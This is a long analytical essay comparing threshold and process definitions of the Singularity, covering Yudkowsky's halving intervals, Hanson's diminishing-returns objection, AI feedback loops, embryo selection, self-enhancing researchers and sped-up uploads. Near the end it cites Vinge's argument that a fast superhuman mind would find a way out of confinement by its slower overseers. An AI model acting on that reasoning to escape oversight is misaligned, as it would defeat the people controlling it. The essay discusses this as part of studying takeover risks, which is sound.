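Strong singularities will never occur, because physics limits what any computer can do. Kendiukhov accepts this and treats infinity as a convenient way to mark a change of regime. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, likewise treats the vertical line on the graph as a sign that the model must break down somewhere before it. For this reason, Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an "intelligence explosion", which is a rapid rise far beyond human level, from an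 "intelligence singularity", which is infinite intelligence in finite time.

A real process can follow a diverging curve for a long time and then leave it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a 1960 model under which continued growth would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. Population did rise from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. No process would meet a definition of the Singularity that required actual divergence, and a definition that accepts a temporary resemblance needs to specify how long it must last.

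A narrow range of growth rates lies between exponential growth and divergence in finite time. If dI/dt is proportional to I·log(I), I grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at all times. Kendiukhov also notes this case, and Forethought argues that it could arise if AI researchers each became slightly more productive as their number grew. Such a process might transform the world within a few years, but it would not be a strong singularity by Kendiukhov's definition.

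### Yudkowsky's halving intervals

Yudkowsky described runaway improvement more simply in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. As Hutter quotes it, computing speed doubles every two years of work. If AIs equal to human beings take over that work, their speed doubles after two years, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, and the two years' worth after that takes six months. The intervals add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years, by which time speed has doubled infinitely many times.

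Hanson quoted the passage on the Extropians' list in September 1998. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but attacked its assumptions. If hardware progress depended on humanity's total computing power, Hanson wrote, doubling times should have shortened as the population tripled after 1930, and they hadn't. If it depended on the number of people in hardware research, doubling that number next year should halve the doubling time, which he thought nobody would expect.

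Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He wrote that the scenario was implausible because nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would stay constant forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still thought it useful as a lower bound, because it left out improvements in the quality of thought. It also showed that once technology can enhance intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone.

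Hanson's more general objection, made in his comments on Vinge, was that improvements get harder as the easy ones run out. People who expect an explosion often picture an engineer who redesigns himself to be 1 per cent smarter, and assume the next 1 per cent will be no harder to find. Hanson thought this assumption contradicted experience. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve with practice, but ever more slowly. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder".

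This objection is decisive only if difficulty rises fast enough. Suppose the work needed for each doubling in Yudkowsky's illustration grows. If it grows by half each time, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and the total rises from 4 years to 8. If the work doubles each time, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. If the work triples each time, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows.

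The work needed for each improvement in computer chips has risen rather slowly. Thorstad cites economic research which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and he takes this as evidence against an explosion. But with a doubling every two years, that decline means each doubling took only about 14 per cent more work than the last. That would extend Yudkowsky's four years to about four years and eight months. The work has risen much faster in other fields. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjustment for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Nobody has comparable figures for making minds more intelligent, so Hanson's objection shows that an explosion isn't guaranteed, but not that it won't happen.

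The illustration's weaker point is its assumption that faster processors speed up all of the work. Engineers also have to run experiments and build factories, and a faster mind must still wait for these. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The intervals would then be 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and would stay at 0.25 years. From then on, speed would grow sixteenfold every year but never become infinite. Forethought argues more generally that gains of any size can't produce infinity in finite time unless the time for one trip around the loop, which it calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero.

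### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* replaces the halving intervals with a question about returns, namely how much further improvement an AI gets when it invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He introduces the question with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

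The reaction could have grown much faster. Some neutrons emerge only after a delay, from the decay of fission products, and Fermi's reactor needed them to keep going. With the same k from the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky cautions that he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. But the figures show why we can infer little about speed from a gain ratio until we know how long a round takes.

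He describes three positions by their value of k, which corresponds to the gain ratio. If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Most search problems become exponentially harder, so an AI that invests an amount of work w gets back only log(w). If w is 100, the first return is 4.61, using natural logarithms. Reinvesting it raises the return to 4.65, and the next return is 4.651. Computer chess gives this position some support, because a fixed program needs exponentially more computing power for its rating to rise steadily. Vinge considered a similar law in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), where he suggested that the Singularity might fail to happen if the effectiveness of software grew only logarithmically with hardware power.

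Logarithmic returns don't always make growth fizzle, though. In Kendiukhov's version, the logarithm of intelligence multiplies growth that is already exponential, so the result is faster than exponential. A claim that returns are "logarithmic" is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies the input and the output.

Yudkowsky uses "intelligence combustion" for the case where k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades as clever people reinvested their gains, and on this view AI would gradually raise the growth rate. He attributes a similar view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. An "intelligence explosion" requires a k far above 1. In favour of an explosion, Yudkowsky argues that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*,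 so returns on better brains can't have been falling off exponentially. He calls this summary of the evidence incredibly oversimplified. Evolution also had no deadline or budget, so its record is weak evidence of how hard the same steps would be for engineers.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the process into three loops that run at different speeds. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods and other software, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories. The table gives the paper's estimates for each loop once AI does all the relevant work. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten in effective computing power.

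| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new AI | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 5, using energy captured on Earth |

By the same estimates, all three loops together have about a 90 per cent chance of accelerating. The authors call the numbers very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

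A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, which corresponds to a p above 1 in the growth equation. For software, Davidson and colleagues give a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If machines do all the research, and their research effort grows in proportion to their efficiency, then at the central estimate each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before. At the bottom of the range, each takes nearly three times as long as the one before. The range is therefore too wide to show whether software progress would accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names two further obstacles: a fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of AI could take months to train. It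 argues that both have plausible workarounds.

The loops also make the three conditions harder to apply. Most of these estimates concern how efficiently AI uses computing power, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that an explosion in efficiency is an explosion of labour. A laboratory that can run a million copies of the same mind has far more workers, but none of them is more intelligent. Whether the first condition is met then depends on whether we apply it to a single copy or to the whole workforce.

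The word "continue" also becomes harder to apply. In what Davidson and colleagues call their bumpy scenario, software improves very fast and slows down after about three orders of magnitude, then years later, chips and factories drive a second surge. We can't tell from the process definition whether this is one Singularity with a pause or two separate ones, because it lacks a rule for how long a process may stall before it counts as over.

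### Why define the Singularity by the process

The main reason to define the Singularity as a process is that many of its feared effects come from AI improving AI, rather than from reaching any particular level of intelligence. Forethought lists several. If AI speeds up its own development, its abilities may outpace safety research and society's ability to respond. A single badly designed AI could corrupt all of its successors. Larger jumps between versions would give people less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately capable ones. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals could soon be far ahead. A single superhumanly intelligent machine that never improved anything would not raise these problems in the same way.

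The process definition also allows for a warning before AI exceeds human-level intelligence. Kendiukhov suggests watching for growth that bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line. If AI begins to speed up its own development before it reaches human level, the bend should appear early.

The drawback of this definition is that nobody can know after a few rounds of self-improvement whether the process will continue. *Singularity Analysis*, an early essay by Yudkowsky, concedes that a self-improving AI could hit a bottleneck, "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels".

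If that happened, the early rounds would have looked just like the start of a Singularity without being one. People might only be able to date the process afterwards, as economists date recessions.

### Science and schooling

The main weakness of the process definition is that it allows the Singularity to have begun long ago. Vinge recalled in 1998 that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said that one version of the Singularity, in which society and its machines grow into a single greater being, had happened centuries earlier. Sullivan argued in a post to the Extropians' list, titled *Singularity: been there, done that*, that language, money, writing and law had let people cooperate in making things no single mind can grasp. He concluded that the Singularity had already happened or that we were in the middle of it.

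Schooling meets all three conditions. Teachers improve their pupils' reasoning, and some of those pupils become teachers or study how people learn, then teach the next generation better. Hanson pointed out that average IQ scores had risen dramatically over the twentieth century as the world learned better ways to think and teach. He stressed that the rise was steady to show that it hadn't exploded. But a steady rise means a gain ratio of about 1, which is enough for the total to grow without limit, so it is also evidence that schooling already qualified as a Singularity under the bare process definition.

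Science fits the self-improvement definition at least as well, since it produces instruments and methods that scientists use to make further discoveries. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding (2020) observes that computer programs already perform calculations no human could, and that engineers in nearly every field depend on them to design new tools. In his view, superhuman abilities already help to build more superhuman abilities, and this has produced continued growth rather than an abrupt explosion.

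Some critics of the intelligence explosion argue that civilisation already improves itself. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who describes civilisation as a system that is "already self-improving, and has been for a long time". According to de Vries's *Until Its Time Comes*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang holds that recursive self-improvement takes place in civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. Both use the point to argue that no single machine will improve itself far beyond us. The point is equally damaging to the definition of the Singularity as continuing self-improvement, because a word that covers the last few thousand years of history can't also name a transition that people hope for or fear.

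### Restrictions and what they cost

One remedy is to require a gain ratio above 1, which excludes the steady rise in IQ scores but may still include human history. According to Forethought, the economist Michael Kremer found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. He modelled population and productivity with curves that go to infinity in finite time. If those quantities stand in for humanity's combined intelligence, the Singularity would have begun in the Stone Age and ended around 1970, when population growth stopped following that curve. The requirement also excludes too much, because machines that added the same amount to their intelligence every week for a century wouldn't meet it, even though they would far surpass us.

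Requiring a minimum pace, such as a doubling of intelligence within a year, would exclude past self-improvement. But any such figure is a matter of choice, and Davidson and colleagues admit that the speed needed for an intelligence explosion is "ultimately fairly arbitrary". Thorstad shows that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence that doubles every two years takes twenty. A minimum pace would also rule out the slow transition that Vinge hoped for, and it would turn the process into another threshold, since the Singularity would begin when improvement first became fast enough.

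Another possibility is to require that a single mind improve itself. There is a precedent in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which denies that companies and the scientific community are superintelligences because "they are not intellects". You can't hold a conversation with the scientific community, and in many fields it performs much worse than one brain. The requirement would exclude Sullivan's firms and Chollet's civilisation. Unfortunately, it would also exclude the clinic whose patients enhance one another, as well as Good's explosion if each machine designs a separate successor.

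We could instead require that the improved minds do all the work themselves. Forethought deliberately avoids this requirement, using "recursive self-improvement" even when humans still do almost everything or the gains soon fade. That usage suits a study of how loops behave, but as a definition of the Singularity it would include Sullivan's chip designers. The strict version excludes too much, because one remaining human technician would be enough to delay the Singularity, even if machines did everything else and improved a thousandfold each year.

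The best-justified restriction is to count only improvements that reach the mind itself. Yudkowsky argues that farming, science and computers all brought gains, but people could not use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better basic algorithms for thinking. Each generation started again with much the same brain. He expects an AI's growth to be much steeper because it could change the equivalent parts of itself. This restriction excludes schooling and science from the Singularity without setting a minimum speed of improvement.

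Restricting the definition to improvements in the mind itself requires deciding where the mind ends. Yudkowsky counts an AI's purchase of server time as self-improvement, but a scientist who buys a faster computer hasn't enlarged her brain. Sullivan would say that the difference is smaller than it looks, since a designer who hands her calculations to a machine frees her own brain to come up with ideas. Learning also changes the brain, if only in its connections. The restriction works well for extreme cases. A researcher who develops a drug that permanently enlarges her working memory, takes it and returns to her research may have begun a Singularity, while one who reads a statistics textbook has not.

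## A researcher who enhances herself and a child engineered for intelligence

Suppose the researcher who takes her own drug starts with an IQ of 130. The drug adds 10 points. She uses her improved mind to find a second treatment, which adds 5, and then a third, which adds 2.5. The gains keep halving, so her score approaches 150 but never reaches it. About 3.4 million people alive today would score above 150 without any treatment.

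Now suppose geneticists engineer a child who grows up to score 200, above our estimate of 195 for the most intelligent of 8 billion people. She becomes a violinist and takes no interest in how to make minds more intelligent.

The researcher and the engineered child are hypothetical cases designed to separate a level of intelligence from a process of self-improvement, which Good combined. The researcher improves herself but has not reached that level, while the child has reached it but does not improve herself. Because IQ measures rank, the test relies on the fiction that every IQ point is an equal step in intelligence.

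| Case | Threshold definition (ablest person) | Process definition |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who gains 10, 5, 2.5 and so on | No, because she stays below 150 | Yes if repeated self-improvement is enough, no if the total must be able to grow without limit |
| Child engineered to 200 who becomes a violinist | Yes, once she overtakes the ablest adult | No, because nobody uses her intelligence to improve a mind |

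The process definition can be read as including or excluding the researcher, because her total gain has a limit. Chalmers uses almost the same series to show how an intelligence explosion could fail. In his version, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent and so on, which compounds to a total gain of about 21 per cent. His core sense of "singularity" is the explosion, so he would presumably not count her case as one.

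A small change to her gains removes the doubt. If the nth treatment adds 10/n points, her total gain grows very slowly but has no upper limit. She would be at about 175 after fifty treatments and would need more than 370 treatments to pass 195. She would meet even the strict version of the process definition for as long as she kept working, but she would die long before she overtook the most able human.

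The violinist's case is also hard to date. IQ tests compare children with others of the same age. A score of 200 at the age of eight would put her ahead of other eight-year-olds, but the best living physicist would still reason better than she does. If the geneticists did their work in 2030, the Singularity would come under the threshold definition when she overtook the most able adult, perhaps around 2050, and nobody would notice the day it happened.

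### Ten points every round

Suppose instead that every treatment adds 10 points. The table compares this researcher with the one whose gains halve, and with a third woman who starts at 180 and whose gains also halve.

| Treatments taken | Starts at 130, gains halve | Starts at 130, gains 10 each time | Starts at 180, gains halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 | 180 |
| 1 | 140 | 140 | 190 |
| 2 | 145 | 150 | 195 |
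| 3 | 147.5 | 160 | 197.5 |
| 6 | 149.7 | 190 | 199.7 |
| 7 | 149.8 | 200 | 199.8 |

The case of the woman who gains 10 points each round meets both definitions, but at different dates. If she starts in 2030 and each round takes three years, the Singularity begins under the process definition with the first round, which ends in 2033 with her score at 140. Under the threshold definition, it comes with the seventh round, in 2051, when she reaches 200 and passes the highest-scoring person alive, at 195. If that person scored 202 instead, it would come with the eighth round, in 2054.

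Neither date clearly marks the Singularity. In 2033 the researcher is no more intelligent than some 30 million other people, and nobody can yet know that a second treatment will follow. By 2051 she has been improving herself for nearly two decades, and the seventh treatment is no more remarkable than the sixth. Someone who wanted to regulate her work would need the early date, but the later one marks when she could do things no human had done.

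The woman who starts at 180 is a problem for the threshold definition because whether she meets it depends partly on how intelligent she was before any enhancement. She goes through the same process as the first researcher, with the same gains in the same order, but she passes 195 at her third treatment and the first researcher never does. With a first gain of 10 points, a researcher who starts at 130 needs a gain ratio (each gain divided by the one before) above about 0.85 to pass 195 eventually, while one who starts at 180 needs a ratio above only about 0.33.

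A defender could reply that this is as it should be, since the definition concerns the level of intelligence a mind reaches. That seems to me the right reading, but it makes the threshold a poor guide to how powerful an enhancement technology is.

### Who extends the method

The same defender can argue that the violinist matters even if she never opens a textbook, because her existence proves that a technique for making such minds works. Her importance then depends on whether somebody can improve the technique. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. He uses the idea to argue that human-level AI would soon lead to AI more intelligent than the ablest human. Programmers can improve almost any program, and they can give a learning system a better learning algorithm. If either method produced human-level AI, an improved version should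 soon produce more intelligent AI.

Ordinary reproduction has produced every human-level mind so far, but Chalmers says it is "not obviously extendible". If people have better sex, he says, it doesn't follow that their babies will be geniuses. His other example is brain emulation, since beyond a certain point, copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the copy more intelligent. He allows that genetic engineering may make reproduction extendible. LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* lists reproduction as a known non-extendible method without this qualification, though the engineered child is the kind of exception Chalmers allows for.

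Even an extendible method needs someone to extend it. Suppose the geneticists who produced the violinist continue, and the next two children they engineer score 210 and 220 and also become musicians. The scores rise by 10 points at a time, like those of the steady researcher, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from a graph of the scores. But ordinary geneticists do all the work, so the Singularity has not begun under the process definition. Under the threshold definition, it came with the first child, and the later children add nothing to it.

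If the first child joins the clinic instead of an orchestra and finds an improvement that the geneticists would have missed or found years later, her added intelligence has contributed to the next gain. This is one cycle of self-improvement, but the process definition also requires the next child to do the same.

Good's argument suggests that a researcher who tried to enhance herself would succeed. A participant in *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, tested the argument by replacing the machine with an "ultraintelligent person" who improves people. Others accepted the parallel but objected that even someone three standard deviations above von Neumann would lack the time and memory to become an expert in every field, and so would not meet Good's definition. They also argued that being the best of one's kind doesn't guarantee the ability to make something better,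 since a wasp that far surpassed all other wasps still couldn't build a simple computer.

At 200, the child is only five points above the ablest unenhanced person. If improving a human brain takes thousands of specialists, she may bring the next improvement forward by only a few weeks. Chalmers separates two abilities that Good treated as one. An explosion needs an ability that makes its owner better at creating minds with more of that same ability, which may or may not be closely linked to intelligence in general. A treatment could raise the researcher's score on every test without making her better at finding treatments.

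The violinist may have that ability and not use it. Chalmers's argument allows for this, since he claims only that explosions will follow "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems, and he lists disinclination alongside disasters and active prevention. One could therefore loosen the process definition to require only the capacity to continue. She might then qualify, but nobody could check, because the only good evidence that a person can improve minds is that she has done it.

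### What embryo selection could do

The best-known estimates of how far genetics could raise intelligence concern embryo selection. A fertility clinic fertilises several eggs and reads the genes in a few cells from each embryo. It then uses a statistical predictor to rank the embryos by expected intelligence and implants the highest-ranked one. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom simulated 10 million couples in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) and found that choosing the best of ten embryos, rather than one at random, adds 11.5 IQ points on average.

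The main assumption is that the embryos' predicted scores have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5 points. Each additional embryo adds less. On the same assumption, the best of a hundred would gain about 19 points and the best of a thousand about 24.

The figure also depends on a very good predictor. Brothers and sisters differ by about half of the genetic variation in the population as a whole. If a predictor captures a share v of the variation in IQ, the expected gain from ten embryos is therefore

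gain = 1.54 × 15 × √(v/2)

A gain of 11.5 points requires v to be about 0.5. *SRG 4* cites research attributing about half of the variation in adults' fluid intelligence to common genetic variants, so the assumption is not absurd. But the predictors it lists, from about 2014, captured only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation. At 2 per cent, the gain is 2.3 points. *Embryo selection*, an online analysis that reflects the science of 2016 and 2017, put the upper limit at 9 points for selecting the best of ten embryos with predictors based on common variants.

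More recent advocates have turned to gene editing, which would not limit parents to the embryos they have. In *How to Make Superbabies*, GeneSmith and kman (2025) argue that even a very clever person's genome contains thousands of variants that lower IQ. They estimate what 300 edits could achieve if researchers had a million genomes paired with test scores, and they expect larger datasets to make the edits far more effective.

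These projections add up many small effects estimated in ordinary people, and nobody knows whether the effects still add up in a person who has hundreds of favourable variants at once. A participant in *SRG 4* objected that the effect of one gene depends on the others. Another answered that simple addition already accounts for most of the inherited variation. That answer holds for people within the usual range, where the data come from, but a child with an IQ of 200 would be well outside it. Direct evidence will also be slow to arrive. A girl selected as an embryo in 2020 can't sit an adult test before the late 2030s, and one edited in 2026 couldn't until the mid-2040s.

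Even if the figure of 11.5 points is right, one generation of selection would raise the average much more than the top score. Suppose parents chose each of 8 billion people from ten embryos. The average would rise by 11.5 points, but the top score would rise by about 5 at most, because nobody could score higher than the best of all 80 billion embryos. That embryo would score about 200, compared with 195 for the best of 8 billion people born without selection. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over fifty years, with large effects possible over several generations.

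They also described a way to compress those generations, called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would select the best embryos, take stem cells from them, and turn the cells into sperm and eggs within six months. They would cross these to make new embryos and repeat the procedure. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making sperm and eggs from such cells. The method would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, unless the scientists used part of each selection to remove harmful genes.

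If every round added 11.5 points and the first parents averaged 130, seven rounds would bring the expected score to about 210. That would take three and a half years, plus pregnancy and childhood. This estimate is generous because selection uses up the variation it depends on.

Iterated embryo selection is not self-improvement, though it closely resembles it. It passes the simple test for the process definition because the seventh round would produce a lower score without the sixth. But the embryos are only the material for the next round, and the people in the laboratory who do the work are no more intelligent than when they started. The test must be whether the added intelligence did some of the work, as the second condition of the definition requires.

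### A person, a family or a civilisation

The engineered child could instead use her intelligence to engineer more intelligent children, who would do the same. Each generation would be more intelligent than the last, although no one would improve herself, since each woman would keep the brain she was born with. The process definition covers this case because it allows for successors.

Children get only half of their genes from each parent, so a family that uses selection loses half of its accumulated advantage each generation if partners come from families without it. Suppose selection adds 11.5 points in the first generation, and the daughter has children with a man whose genes are at her family's original level. Her children inherit half of her advantage, 5.75 points, and selection adds another 11.5, for a total of 17.25. The next generation reaches 20.1. Each increase is half the size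 of the one before, so the family's advantage levels off at 23 points above its original level. If everybody uses selection, partners bring the same advantage and none of it is lost.

| Generation | Points gained by one family that marries outside | Points gained by a population in which everyone selects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 23 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 34.5 |
| 5 | 22.3 | 57.5 |
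| 9 | 23.0 | 103.5 |

The figures assume that genetic effects add up and that siblings keep differing as much as they do now. The gains in the second column would actually slow down too as useful variation ran out, but the contrast between the columns would remain. A family with the same technology as everyone around it behaves like the researcher whose gains halve, while a whole population behaves more like the one who gains 10 points every time. If the family and its partners all started at 130, the family would stall at 153.

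The family could escape this by getting better at selection. To keep gaining 11.5 points a generation while marrying outside, the second generation would have to select for 17.25 points and the third for 23. Given Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the spread among embryos, the second would need to choose the best of roughly 60 embryos and the third the best of more than 500. The third generation would probably need a new technique. The resulting gains would count as self-improvement if the daughters' intelligence produced that technique, but not if they bought it from a clinic like everyone else.

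The unit that improves itself could also be larger than a family. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* argues that individuals do not improve themselves genetically in evolution, and that it is debatable whether individual scientists improve themselves. In both cases the population improves, or more exactly, its gene pool or its stock of scientific knowledge does. The essay warns against confusing that knowledge with IQ. Scientists' IQs have probably not risen since Galileo's time, and the average may have fallen because there are so many more scientists now, but the community's knowledge has grown enormously.

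The essay treats evolution and science alike, although the improved parts deliberately make further improvements only in science. An engineered population would combine the two, because its members would have better brains and would use them to choose their children's genes. Schooling and science, by contrast, leave each new generation with much the same brain. The "self" in "self-improvement" can therefore be a person, a family or a whole civilisation without changing the verdict, provided that the gains reach brains and those brains carry out the next round of improvement. But the choice of unit affects how long each round takes.

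For a family or a population, a round of improvement takes at least twenty years. At 25 years per generation, nine generations of selection would take 225 years to raise a population's average intelligence from 100 to about 203, above the most intelligent person alive today. The researcher who gains 10 points every three years passes the same level in 21 years.

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, draws a very similar contrast. He first describes parents who choose and then design their children's genes, until each generation of "sentient biological machines" designs a more intelligent one. He expects this to lead to superintelligence over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. He calls it a momentous discontinuity but "not a Biosingularity". The case meets both definitions, since the descendants surpass every present human and each gain helps to produce the next, so he must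 be adding a requirement of speed. By that standard, nine generations of embryo selection would not be a Singularity, however much they raised intelligence.

Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* is less strict. It defines the Singularity as the time when technology progresses infinitely fast, and concentrates on the technological route because it is shorter than alternatives such as "the biological one". On this view, a slower route could still lead to the Singularity, although it is hard to see how generations of at least twenty years could ever produce infinitely fast progress.

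### Adults who edit their own genes

Pearce puts his hope in adults who edit their own genes, and so do not have to wait for a child to grow up. He expects them to start with single genes, then edit clusters, and eventually hundreds, using software to model the results. Like the researcher who enhances herself, they would get better at finding the next improvement each time, but there would be thousands of them.

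Pearce's own example suggests how hard self-enhancement would be. Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same change and then adds a variant of a second gene to dull the pain. He concedes that the factors to consider would soon multiply and that most of the risks are still unknown.

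Pearce also says formal trials would be difficult because long-lived subjects would need decades of observation and everyone except an identical twin is genetically unique. This is one reason he expects people to experiment on themselves without permission. But people who skip the trial still don't know whether an edit works. If finding out takes decades, each round of editing takes decades, and editing adults loses much of its advantage over engineering children. A person's IQ score can easily vary by a few points from one sitting to the next, so the researcher whose gains halve could not tell from a test whether her third treatment had added 2.5 points or nothing.

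*The biological intelligence explosion*, a forum post, makes a more cautious case for the same route. Its author thinks doctors might be able to safely alter dozens or hundreds of genes in adults within a couple of decades. Researchers could then treat themselves, have better ideas and find the next set of genes to alter. The author expects this process to reach its limit well before AI does, because the researchers would have to work on living brains inside human bodies. But those brains evolved to cope with scarce food, and the author suggests that a modern person could feed a brain that used ten times as much energy.

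A commenter answered that the problem was blood supply rather than food. Blood leaving the brain has already given up much of its oxygen, so ten times the energy would require about ten times the blood, more than the whole body normally receives. The brain would also have to get rid of the heat. The author agreed that both were real problems. They give a physical reason to expect the researcher's gains to shrink at some point, even if her first few treatments each added 10 points, but the exchange does not establish where the limit is.

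Another commenter also thought the biological stage would be short, because a moderately enhanced person would at some point decide that building an AI was easier than enhancing biology further. Chalmers similarly suspects that enhancing biological brains is at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, since living tissue is slow and the brain's design may limit how far it can improve.

The two definitions would again date the Singularity differently if the researcher reached 150, gave up on drugs and used her improved mind to build a machine that surpassed every human being. Under the threshold definition, the Singularity would start with the machine, since she never crosses the threshold herself. Under the process definition, it would have started with her first drug treatment, provided that the machine goes on to improve itself or build a better one.

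One commenter in the same discussion imagined that genetic engineering gave us "a planet full of Einsteins" and no more. They doubted that this was an intelligence explosion but still called it a singularity, because we could not foresee what such a world would do. None of these people would exceed the most intelligent human, so the threshold definition excludes them if it applies to individual minds. If human level means humanity working together, they would easily exceed it, because 8 billion Einsteins could do far more than the present population. If they looked for further improvements and found none, self-improvement would have ended after one very large round.

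### Whether she is still the same person

A researcher who raises her IQ from 130 to 200 in seven steps may wonder whether she will still exist at the end. Vinge's comparison to an embryo becoming a child, in his reply to Lorrey, bears on her question. He granted that one could argue the child is simply an enhanced embryo, and that the child in a sense contains the embryo, but he still thought the change was too large for Lorrey's word "horizon".

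Vinge had made the point from the opposite perspective in *Technological Singularity*. He argued that a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to grow or end up repeating itself. He asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the soul it used to be, once it had grown enough and looked back. The later mind would be everything the earlier one was, "but vastly more".

The analogy fits some changes better than others. The researcher with an IQ of 140 remembers having one of 130 and continues the same project, whereas an embryo has no memories or plans for the child to inherit. Each of the researcher's steps is small enough that her colleagues would not doubt who she was. If she becomes a different person at all, it must be through all the steps together. A woman of eighty may likewise share little with the girl she was at four, though most of us would still call them the same person.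 A gain of 70 IQ points is also far smaller than the change Vinge had in mind, which was closer to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

The process definition doesn't depend on whether she survives as the same person. If the woman at 200 is a new person, the researcher has produced a more intelligent successor, which the definition covers. The threshold definition doesn't depend on who she is either, but it does depend on whether we still class her as human. Chalmers notes that enhanced people would count as human at first, so in one sense they would not have greater-than-human intelligence. He avoids this difficulty by fixing the human baseline at current standards. He also counts people with brain implants as artificial systems, but leaves it unclear whether a wholly biological enhanced brain should count. Under his rules, a researcher who used implants could become an AI of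 greater than human level, while the engineered child, with the same score, might not qualify.

Whether anyone was enhanced depends on how the geneticists produced the child. If they edited an embryo's genes, we can say that they made its future intelligence higher than it would have been. If they selected her from among ten embryos, they raised nobody's intelligence, because ranking the embryos did not change her genes. Their choice meant that a more intelligent child was born instead of one of her potential siblings.

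The researcher's view of her own identity could still affect whether the process continues, because she has to want the next treatment. At 160, she may stop because she concludes that at 200 she would be a different person, with little interest in the people she now loves. After three treatments, she would still be less intelligent than a quarter of a million unenhanced people.

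## Sped-up minds, organisations and machines that do not improve themselves

Suppose the researcher with an IQ of 130 leaves her brain unchanged, and engineers scan it and run the upload a thousand times faster than the original. The upload would get through a forty-year career in about two weeks. Apart from her speed, she would be exactly as clever as she was before the scan.

### An upload a thousand times faster than a brain

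In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined. In his example, if you were locked in your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would surely find a way out over some years of your own time.

Vinge thus thought speed alone was dangerous, but he expected "strong superhumanity" to involve much more than running a mind faster. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At the upload's rate, the dog would live those thousand years in one calendar year.

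In his 1998 message to the Extropians' list, Vinge applied the distinction to uploaded minds. If they only ran faster, he wrote, they "would not become much greater within themselves", though the outside world would still face a form of superhumanity. Whether such uploads meet the threshold definition depends on whether speed counts as intelligence.

Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same answers. He notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. But he finds it hard to separate speed from intelligence, because many programs make better decisions when they have more time. This benefit can run out, as in noughts and crosses, where a perfect strategy is easy to learn and a player who knows it gains nothing from thinking a thousand times faster.

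The upload's advantage is clearest when there is a deadline. If she and the best lawyer alive each have a week to prepare a case, the upload has nineteen years of thinking time and would probably win. Without a deadline, the original researcher could eventually do everything the upload can do. If a physicist could find even one theory that the upload never would, she fails Good's standard of surpassing the ablest person at everything.

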